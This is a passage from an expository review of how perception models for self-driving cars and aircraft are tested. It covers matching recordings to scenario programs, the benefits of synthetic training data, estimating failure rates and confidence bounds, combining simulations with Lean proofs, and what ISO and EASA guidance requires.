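To check a recording, the algorithm first translates each object's behaviour in the program into a finite state machine, with one state for each simple behaviour and conditions for moving between them. A solver then proposes which recorded object corresponds to which object in the program. In the example, it might first assign the stationary car to the role of the moving one, which fails immediately because the moving car never stands still in the program. For each assignment, the algorithm slides a window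 of a chosen length along the recording. At each moment, it works out every state the machines could be in and removes those that contradict the labels. The window matches if every object still has at least one possible state at the end.

Kim and colleagues prove that the algorithm finds a match if and only if one exists, for a restricted part of the Scenic language in which behaviour depends only on the current situation. The guarantee applies to the labels, so wrong labels still lead to wrong answers. In a test on 20 real videos, five for each of four scenarios, the algorithm gave the right answer for 16. The researchers traced its mistakes to the behaviour labels, which came from a prediction model. In one video, the model labelled a car that was turning left as switching from a left turn to a right turn.

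Two vision-language models from 2024, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, scored 60% and 45%. Unlike the algorithm, they also had to identify the objects in the images, and newer models may do much better. The difference in speed was larger. The algorithm took 0.06 seconds on average, compared with 41 seconds for GPT-4o and 6 seconds for Claude 3.5. The algorithm's running time grows roughly in proportion to the length of the recording, but exponentially with the number of objects. Eight similar objects can be assigned roles in 40,320 ways, and the algorithm reached its 10-second limit on such a scene.

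A match can be weaker evidence than it seems, because it shows only that the program could produce the recording. A recording that the program would produce once in a million samples counts as much as a typical one. In the lane-change program, a car that stays more than 15 metres from the stationary car also matches, although nothing happens. The search also ignores any feature that the labels leave out. If a detector misses traffic cones in front of an orange car, and the labels don't record colour, the search will return cones in front of cars of every colour.

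If the search finds suitable matches, the engineer can simply run the model on them. If the model also fails on these real images, the weakness is real. If it succeeds, the simulated failure may be an artefact of the simulator, but a few successes prove little, because a model's faults may appear only some of the time. If the search finds nothing, the engineer learns that the dataset doesn't contain the scenario, which is useful if the model was trained on that dataset. Kim and colleagues tested only the retrieval and did not check whether a simulated failure also occurred on real footage.

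Recordings also can't show whether a car would crash. If the model misses a pedestrian and the controller therefore wouldn't have braked, the next recorded image still comes from a drive in which the car braked. Recordings can be used to find failures of the perception model, but testing the whole system for failures requires a simulator or a test track.

### The equal-training comparison

The second question, whether synthetic images help a model on real ones, is easier to test because it needs only a real test set. But *Rethinking Driving World Model as Synthetic Data Generator for Perception Tasks* (Zeng, Wu and colleagues, 2025) argues that comparisons in earlier work on generated driving videos unfairly favoured synthetic data. Researchers typically trained one detector on synthetic data and then on real data, and compared it with another trained only on real data for half as many epochs,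 or passes through the training set.

Zeng and colleagues therefore trained the real-data baseline for longer. They used nuScenes, a collection of real drives recorded by six cameras, with 28,130 training samples. The figures are mean average precision on real validation data:

| Training data | Standard training | Twice the epochs |
|---|---|---|
| Real only | 34.5 | 38.4 |
| Real and synthetic (Panacea) | – | 37.1 |
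| Real and synthetic (SubjectDrive) | – | 38.1 |
| Real and 420 synthetic samples (Dream4Drive) | 36.1 | 38.7 |

The Panacea and SubjectDrive generators seem to add 2.6 and 3.6 points over the standard baseline, but they fall 1.3 and 0.3 points below a baseline given equal training, so the apparent benefit came from training for longer. The same table lists even lower scores for DriveDreamer and MagicDrive, but their scores on a combined measure are about 11 points below the baseline's, which suggests that they used different detectors.

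Dream4Drive, Zeng and colleagues' own generator, inserts a new object into a real video. Most earlier generators start from the layout of an existing scene, so they reproduce the same arrangement of objects. Dream4Drive places a 3D model at a chosen position, calculates how the object appears from each camera, and reduces the background to maps of depth, surface direction and edges. A video diffusion model then generates the complete scene, including shadows and reflections. The 420 additional samples amount to 1.5% of the real data.

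At this resolution and with double training, the gain is only 0.3 points, which could easily be chance. It is larger with sharper images. Zeng and colleagues also tested plain pasting, in which they rendered the same 3D models straight onto the video without repainting it:

| Training length | Real only | With pasted objects | With Dream4Drive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 36.1 | 40.1 | 40.7 |
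| Twice | 42.2 | 42.9 | 43.6 |
| Three times | 43.1 | 43.1 | 44.5 |

After standard training, pasting alone accounts for 4.0 of the 4.6 points gained, so most of the benefit at that stage comes from new objects in new places, and realism adds little. When training is three times as long, pasting no longer helps, but Dream4Drive still adds 1.4 points. Doubling the training length on real data alone adds 6.1 points, more than the synthetic samples add at any training length. Engineers with only real data should first check that they have trained for long enough.

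The tables give no margins of error, so differences of less than a point are hard to interpret, and these include most of the results on where to insert objects. Distant objects gave 40.5 and close ones 39.7, a gap Zeng and colleagues attribute to close objects blocking the view of everything else. They chose the scenes for variety rather than to target the detector's failures, so the experiment supports adding new arrangements of objects but doesn't test targeting.

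### Remedies, labels and control

Attempts to narrow the gap between rendered and real images can weaken the two main advantages of a simulator, which are exact labels and the ability to change one feature at a time.

| Remedy | Labels | Control over single features |
|---|---|---|
| Model the sensor in more detail | Stay exact | Stays complete |
| Mix in real data | Real part needs separate labelling | Only in the synthetic part |
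| Translate rendered images to look real | Correct only if objects stay in place | Other features may change too |
| Insert objects into real video, then repaint it | Correct only if the model keeps the object as placed | Over the object, little over the background |

Domain adaptation methods help a model trained on one kind of data work on another. One approach is to alter the rendered images, for example with a generative adversarial network, in which one network learns to change the images until a second can't tell them from real ones. The second network is trained only to distinguish real images from altered ones, so the first may add or erase objects to make an image look real. If real streets have more trees than the simulated ones, it may paint trees over distant cars, leaving labels for cars that are no longer visible. Another approach leaves the images and labels unchanged and trains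 the perception model to represent both kinds of data similarly. The model can still confuse categories if, say, pedestrians are much more common in one dataset than in the other.

Mixing in real data is the simplest remedy, because it exposes the model to real textures and sensor noise without changing any synthetic label. In Dream4Drive, real samples make up more than 98% of the mix. But real images have their own correlations. If nearly all the real night scenes are also wet, adding dry synthetic night scenes weakens the correlation between darkness and wet conditions but doesn't remove it.

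Generative video models can add shadows and reflections that plain pasting lacks, but they may make the labels less accurate. When Zeng and colleagues trained a detector for two or three times the standard length, it estimated the orientation of objects slightly better with pasted objects than with repainted ones. They suggest this is because pasted objects align perfectly with their labelled boxes. Repainted objects still gave better detection overall, so a small loss of label accuracy can be acceptable in training data. The same loss is more serious in a test set, where a wrong label makes a correct answer count as an error.

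Repainting also makes controlled comparisons harder. The benchmark *Fail2Drive* (2026) pairs each unusual driving situation with an ordinary one at the same place and with the same traffic, so that only the unusual element differs. *Fail2Drive* doesn't claim that its results transfer directly to real roads, and it mentions video models such as Cosmos-Transfer as a way to narrow the gap. But if a video model repaints the two scenes separately, they may also differ in lighting or texture, much as in an entangled generator. An engineer would then have to repaint each pair several times to separate the effect of the situation from that of the repainting.

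A perception model may respond differently to a realistic generated image than to a real one. Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception*, trained ten diffusion generators to produce counterparts of real street images and ran three fixed perception models on 96 pairs. Agreement on where the road was drivable was lowest for the generator whose images were closest to their intended appearance, with an average overlap of 0.38 between the areas marked in the real and generated images. It was highest, at 0.58, for the generator whose images were furthest from their intended appearance.

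They also examined what each model relied on. For each image, they searched for a small change that would shift the model's output by a set amount, and treated the changed pixels as the decisive evidence. A steering model might, for example, give the same angle for both images of a pair but rely on lane markings in the real one and on an artefact in the sky in the generated one. On 60 further pairs, how closely the outputs agreed had almost no correlation with how much the maps of evidence differed (−0.07 to −0.02).

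A very noisy map would also produce correlations near zero. To check for this, the researchers planted a known difference, and their measure detected it. But when they drew the maps with a second method, the ranking of the generators changed for two of the three models. Training the generators to make the maps agree did not significantly improve the agreement. For now, such maps are more useful for finding suspicious pairs for a person to inspect than for certifying a generator.

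## What a designed test set can establish

Even if every rendered image looked exactly like a photograph, the meaning of a test result would still depend on how engineers chose the scenes. They may want to support any of four claims about a perception model, and each needs different evidence:

| Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| The model fails on some scene | One legal, correctly labelled scene on which the failure recurs |
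| The tests include every listed combination | A list of features and values, rules that exclude impossible combinations, and a test for each remaining one |
| The failure rate in use is below some bound | Random tests with known probabilities, and a sound estimate of how often each kind of scene occurs in use |
| The model never fails in a certain region | A proof that covers every scene in the region |

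Evidence for one claim may provide no support for another. A test set can include every listed combination even if the model gets every test wrong, because coverage does not depend on the model's answers. Cheng and colleagues therefore treat the completeness of the data and the correctness of the model as separate properties. A single counterexample refutes the fourth claim for any region that contains it, but hardly affects the third, since even a model with a failure rate as low as one in a million scenes has counterexamples.

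### From a test score to a failure rate

Suppose engineers run 1,000 tests. They place 500 in a hard region, such as rain at dusk, which makes up 1% of real use, and the model fails 100 of them. It also fails 5 of the other 500. The raw failure rate is 105/1,000, or 10.5%. To estimate the rate in use, the engineers have to weight each region by its share of use:

0.01 × 100/500 + 0.99 × 5/500 = 0.0119, or about 1.2%.

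The raw rate is almost nine times too high, because half the tests come from scenes that the model rarely encounters.

Importance weighting applies the same correction to individual scenes. Let p(x) be the probability of scene x in use, q(x) the probability that the test sampler draws it, and f(x) a function that is 1 if the model fails on x and 0 otherwise. The estimated failure rate from n tests is

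(1/n) × Σ f(xᵢ) × p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ).

In the example, the weight p/q is 0.01/0.5 = 0.02 for a hard scene and 0.99/0.5 = 1.98 for any other scene. One failure on an ordinary scene therefore counts as much as 99 failures on hard scenes.

The result depends on the assumed probabilities. The same test results would give a rate of 1.95% if the hard region made up 5% of use, and 4.8% if it made up 20%. More simulator tests cannot correct a wrong share, so the share has to be estimated from traffic counts, weather records or similar data.

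The 100 failures in the hard region also do little to make the estimate more precise. With 5 failures in 500 ordinary tests, the 95% confidence interval for the ordinary failure rate runs from about 0.3% to 2.3%, so the overall rate could be from about 0.5% to 2.5%. To estimate the overall rate as precisely as possible, the engineers would have placed only about 40 of the 1,000 tests in the hard region. Concentrating on hard scenes makes more sense when ordinary scenes almost never cause a failure. If only 1 in 100,000 ordinary scenes caused one, the most precise estimate would come from putting more than half the tests in the hard region.

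Weighting by region also assumes that the tests within each region are typical of it. Wiesbrock recommends dividing the operating conditions until the failure rate is likely to be the same throughout each region, but concedes that this can hardly be done systematically. The assumption fails if a guided search has picked the worst scenes in each region. With cross-entropy sampling, engineers can record the distribution used for each draw and calculate the correct weights. Bayesian optimisation usually picks the next scene by a fixed rule, so there is no sampling probability q(x) to divide by. The failures it finds are valid counterexamples, but engineers cannot calculate a failure rate from them.

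### How much a run of passes proves

If a model's true failure rate is p, it passes all of n independent random tests with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. This probability falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After n tests without a failure, engineers can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. At this confidence level, they need about 300 tests without a failure to bound the rate at 1%, and about 3 million to bound it at one in a million. One failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n, and five raise it to about 10.5/n. With no failures, the bound at 99.9% confidence is about 6.9/n.

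If engineers require a model to pass every test, they need few tests but will reject many good models. A model with a failure rate of 0.5%, half the permitted 1%, has only a 22% chance of passing 300 tests in a row. Wiesbrock gives a formula for the number of tests needed when some failures are allowed. If engineers want at most a 5% chance of rejecting the model with the 0.5% failure rate, and at most a 5% chance of accepting one with a failure rate of 1%, they need about 3,100 tests.

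These formulas require independent tests. Suppose a test set has 10,000 video frames from 100 drives, and the model tends to get either all the frames in a drive right or all of them wrong. The number of independent tests is then closer to 100 than to 10,000, so the bound when the model makes no errors is closer to 3% than to 0.03%. Halton points are not independent random draws either, so the 3/n bound does not apply to them, however evenly they cover the space.

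A low overall failure rate can also hide a high rate for one group. In an example from Wiesbrock, a railway system is allowed to miss a person on the track at most once in 100 million cases. It misses people with light skin once in 10 billion cases and people with dark skin twice in 100 million. If the groups are equally common, the average is almost exactly the permitted rate, although the system misses people with dark skin 200 times as often as people with light skin. Wiesbrock argues that the requirement has to hold for each group separately. By the 3/n rule, showing this would take 300 million tests per group without a failure. Rendering the images for each group would take about nine and a half years at one image per second.

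### Test data that engineers have already used

When a model gives the correct answer on a counterexample it was trained on, it may have learned to handle similar scenes or only memorised that image. Engineers need to test it on new scenes of the same kind to tell which. To estimate how often the model will fail in use, they need scenes that they did not select for having caused failures.

A test set also becomes less reliable as engineers use its scores to choose between models, even if they never train on it. Suppose they train 20 versions of a detector, each with a true failure rate of 10%, and test them all on the same 1,000 scenes. The measured rates will vary by about one percentage point, and the lowest will typically be about 8.2%. If the engineers keep that version and report its score, they will claim an improvement that does not exist.

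Repeated attempts weaken the 3/n bound in the same way. A model with a failure rate of 1% has about a 5% chance of passing 300 tests in a row. If engineers test 20 such models whose errors are unrelated, there is a 63% chance that at least one will pass. Requiring 600 passes in a row keeps that chance below 5%. But this correction works only if the engineers finalize all 20 models before looking at any results. If they study the failures on the test set and generate similar scenes for the next round of training, the next model depends on the test set, and its score will probably be too good.

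EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, warns in its guidance on machine learning that a test set may no longer be valid if a model does poorly on the final test and developers go back to change the data or the training. They may then have to create a new test set. A scenario program makes this easy, because a new random seed produces scenes that nobody has used. Engineers still need to hold back some car models and backgrounds from training.

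### Combining tests with proofs

Engineers can establish more with a limited number of simulations if they can prove part of what they want to show. *ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) introduces a tool that combines proofs and test results in a single argument about a system in a Scenic environment.

The user divides the system into components and writes contracts for them. A contract consists of an assumption A and a guarantee G, and a run satisfies it if G holds whenever A does. For a laser sensor, the contract could be that if there is no rain or snow, the reported distance is within 0.1 metres of the true distance. A run in the rain satisfies this contract whatever the sensor reports.

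The tool accepts three kinds of evidence that a contract holds:

- Random simulations give a lower bound on the probability, at a chosen confidence level. The tool calculates it exactly from the numbers of passes and failures. Without any failures, it amounts to the rule above.
- A proof in Lean 4, a language for computer-checked mathematics, gives a probability of 1.
- The user can also assume a contract, for example because a manufacturer guarantees it, and state a probability and a confidence level.

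If two contracts hold with probabilities of at least p₁ and p₂, both hold together with a probability of at least p₁ + p₂ − 1, because the worst case is that their failures never coincide. Another rule combines contracts for the same component under different conditions. If one contract covers the runs in which A holds and the other covers the rest, the combined probability is at least

p₁ × P(A) + p₂ × (1 − P(A)).

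This is the same kind of weighted sum as in the example with the hard region. If a proof covers the runs in which A holds, then p₁ is 1 and all the simulations can go to the other runs.

In the first case study, a car has to stay more than 5 metres behind the car ahead. It takes the median of three distance estimates, from a radar, a laser and a camera. The radar is guaranteed to be accurate if the car ahead is at least 1.8 metres wide, and the laser if there is no rain or snow. When both conditions hold, two of the three estimates are within 0.1 metres of the true distance, so the median must be too, whatever the camera reports. This proof covers 35% of the scenes. In the second case study, a drone flies along a wall in the wind, and proofs cover the 53% of scenes with good satellite reception and light enough wind. The table shows the proven lower bounds on the probability that each system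 meets its requirement, after eight hours of simulation:

| System | Tests over all conditions | Tests combined with proofs | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Braking car | 91.55% | 94.59% | 99.8% |
| Drone | 99.61% | 99.81% | 99.9% |

For the car, the combined method gave a better bound after 15 minutes than the other method did after eight hours. Its 94.59% comes from a bound of 95.59% for perception and an assumed 99% for the brakes (95.59 + 99 − 100 = 94.59). The drone's 99.61% comes from passing all 1,752 simulations over all conditions (6.9/1,752 = 0.39%, and 100 − 0.39 = 99.61). In the combined analysis, the drone passed 1,738 simulations outside the proved region, and the tool counted another 1,980 sampled scenes inside it as passes without simulating them.

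The theory assumes that all evidence is independent, but this matters little here. If two pieces of evidence each have 99.9% confidence, both are right with at least 99.8% confidence even if they are dependent.

The test counts for the car are harder to explain. Over all conditions, perception met its contract in 3,374 of 3,594 completed runs, or 93.9%. Outside the guaranteed conditions, it did so in 3,446 of 3,643, or 94.6%. If perception never failed under the guaranteed conditions, as the proof implies, the rate over all conditions should have been about 96.4%. The difference is far too large to be chance. The simulated radar or laser may sometimes have violated the guarantee that the proof assumes, or the two analyses may have used different settings. Running a few hundred simulations under the guaranteed conditions would be an easy way to check the assumption.

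Computer-checked proofs are also becoming easier to produce. Vin and colleagues spent a long time writing the proofs for the car by hand, but the AI tool Claude Code wrote those for the drone in a few minutes. Lean checks every proof, so using AI does not make the result less reliable, though a person still has to check that the contracts state the right requirements.

Neither case study includes a perception model that processes images. The simulated sensors, including the camera, take the true distance or position and add random errors. The results therefore show how to combine evidence about perception, but evidence for a real image-processing model would have to come from rendered or recorded images. The bounds apply only to the simulated systems, and Vin and colleagues leave the gap between simulation and reality to future work.

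### What the car standards ask for

Two International Organization for Standardization (ISO) documents are especially relevant to perception in cars. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise because a function is not good enough for its task, even though nothing has broken. It applies to functions, such as emergency braking, that depend on sensors and algorithms to understand the car's surroundings. ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), extends that standard to AI components.

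The data chapter of ISO/PAS 8800 treats a dataset much like any other safety-related part. Developers analyse how the dataset could contribute to a hazard, derive requirements from this analysis, design and build the dataset, verify and validate it, and maintain it. Designing data in a feature space fits this process well, because each requirement can refer to named features and a program can check whether the dataset meets it.

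But the document sets no general level of coverage or failure rate that would make a dataset good enough. ISO explains that AI has too many uses and changes too quickly for detailed requirements to ensure an acceptably low risk. Each project has to argue, with evidence, that its own system is safe. A carmaker that relies on pairwise coverage therefore has to justify why pairs are enough for its detector, and the evidence that coverage predicts failures is mixed. ISO already lists the document as due for revision.

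### What the aviation regulator asks for

EASA's guidance is more specific. Its second issue, from March 2024, sets objectives for machine learning in aviation and suggests ways to meet them, but it is not yet binding. According to EASA (2026), the agency proposed formal specifications in November 2025, in response to the EU's AI Act, and published a proposed third issue of the guidance in June 2026.

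To check completeness, EASA suggests dividing the range of each operating parameter into intervals and counting the data points in each resulting cell. The cells divide up an abstract feature space, so methods for measuring coverage of such a space provide evidence of completeness directly. These methods cannot show that the list of parameters is complete. EASA expects experts to review the parameters, their ranges and their dependencies, including conditions described in words, such as weather.

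The guidance doesn't specify how fine the cells should be or how many points each one needs. In *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*, Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026) propose that engineers merge related parameters, work out which ones depend on each other, exclude combinations that are impossible or irrelevant to safety, and divide the rest into cells sized according to how critical each parameter is. The test set is complete only if every remaining cell contains at least one test, and the program lists the empty ones.

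Researchers tried this on VerticalCAS, a system that advises pilots to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft. Its inputs include the difference in altitude, both aircraft's vertical speeds and the time until they are closest. Each aircraft can climb or descend at up to 3,200 feet per minute, so the difference in altitude can shrink by at most about 1,070 feet in 10 seconds. If the difference is much larger than that with 10 seconds left, the aircraft cannot collide, and engineers can exclude that combination of inputs. Such rules removed about 60% of the combinations. But a test set without them would not reveal unnecessary warnings in those situations.

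Stefani and colleagues call coverage a prerequisite for correct behaviour, not a guarantee of it. Their example, VerticalCAS, is also simpler than a perception model because it takes only a few numbers as input, whereas a camera image contains much that no list of parameters describes.

EASA's second criterion is representativeness, which means that the data should be independent samples from the right distribution. Engineers can use standard statistical tests to compare the distribution of parameters such as altitude or image brightness with the expected one. But EASA warns that such a comparison may be too shallow for images, since nobody can list every possible background. A scenario program makes the expected distribution explicit, so others can examine and criticise it. Checking whether that distribution matches real operations requires measurements outside the simulator.

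A test set of practical size can rarely be both complete and representative. A representative sample will usually miss the rarest combinations, and a set with equal numbers of every combination contains far too many of the rare ones. Engineers can keep two test sets, or use one complete set and weight its results by how often each combination occurs in operation.

EASA also wants the test data for safety-related applications to share no data points with the training and validation data. This is a minimum requirement, because two successive video frames are different data points but almost the same image. Ideally, the test data should be real, with synthetic data added where appropriate, for example for conditions at or beyond the limits of what the aircraft can safely do. With a few exceptions, a test set made entirely of rendered images would therefore not meet EASA's ideal. A failure found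 in simulation can still help engineers decide what real data to collect or which similar scenes to look for in existing recordings.

For robustness, EASA asks for tests on rare and extreme conditions, on inputs outside the operating conditions, and on adversarial inputs. Searches for counterexamples can supply many of these. In its guidance, EASA describes formal methods as promising but so far limited to local evaluations. Proofs have since covered whole regions of starting positions, though only with very small images.

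Finally, EASA asks for a bound on how much worse a model could do in use than in development. One theoretical bound depends on the VC dimension, a measure of how many different patterns a family of models can fit. For a family with a VC dimension of one million, keeping the gap below one percentage point takes about 120 billion training images under the formula in the guidance. EASA concludes that such bounds are usually of little use for neural networks and suggests using a large test set instead. With 15,000 independent test images, engineers can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is no more than one percentage point above the measured one, if the images come from the same distribution as those in use and nobody has used them to develop the model.
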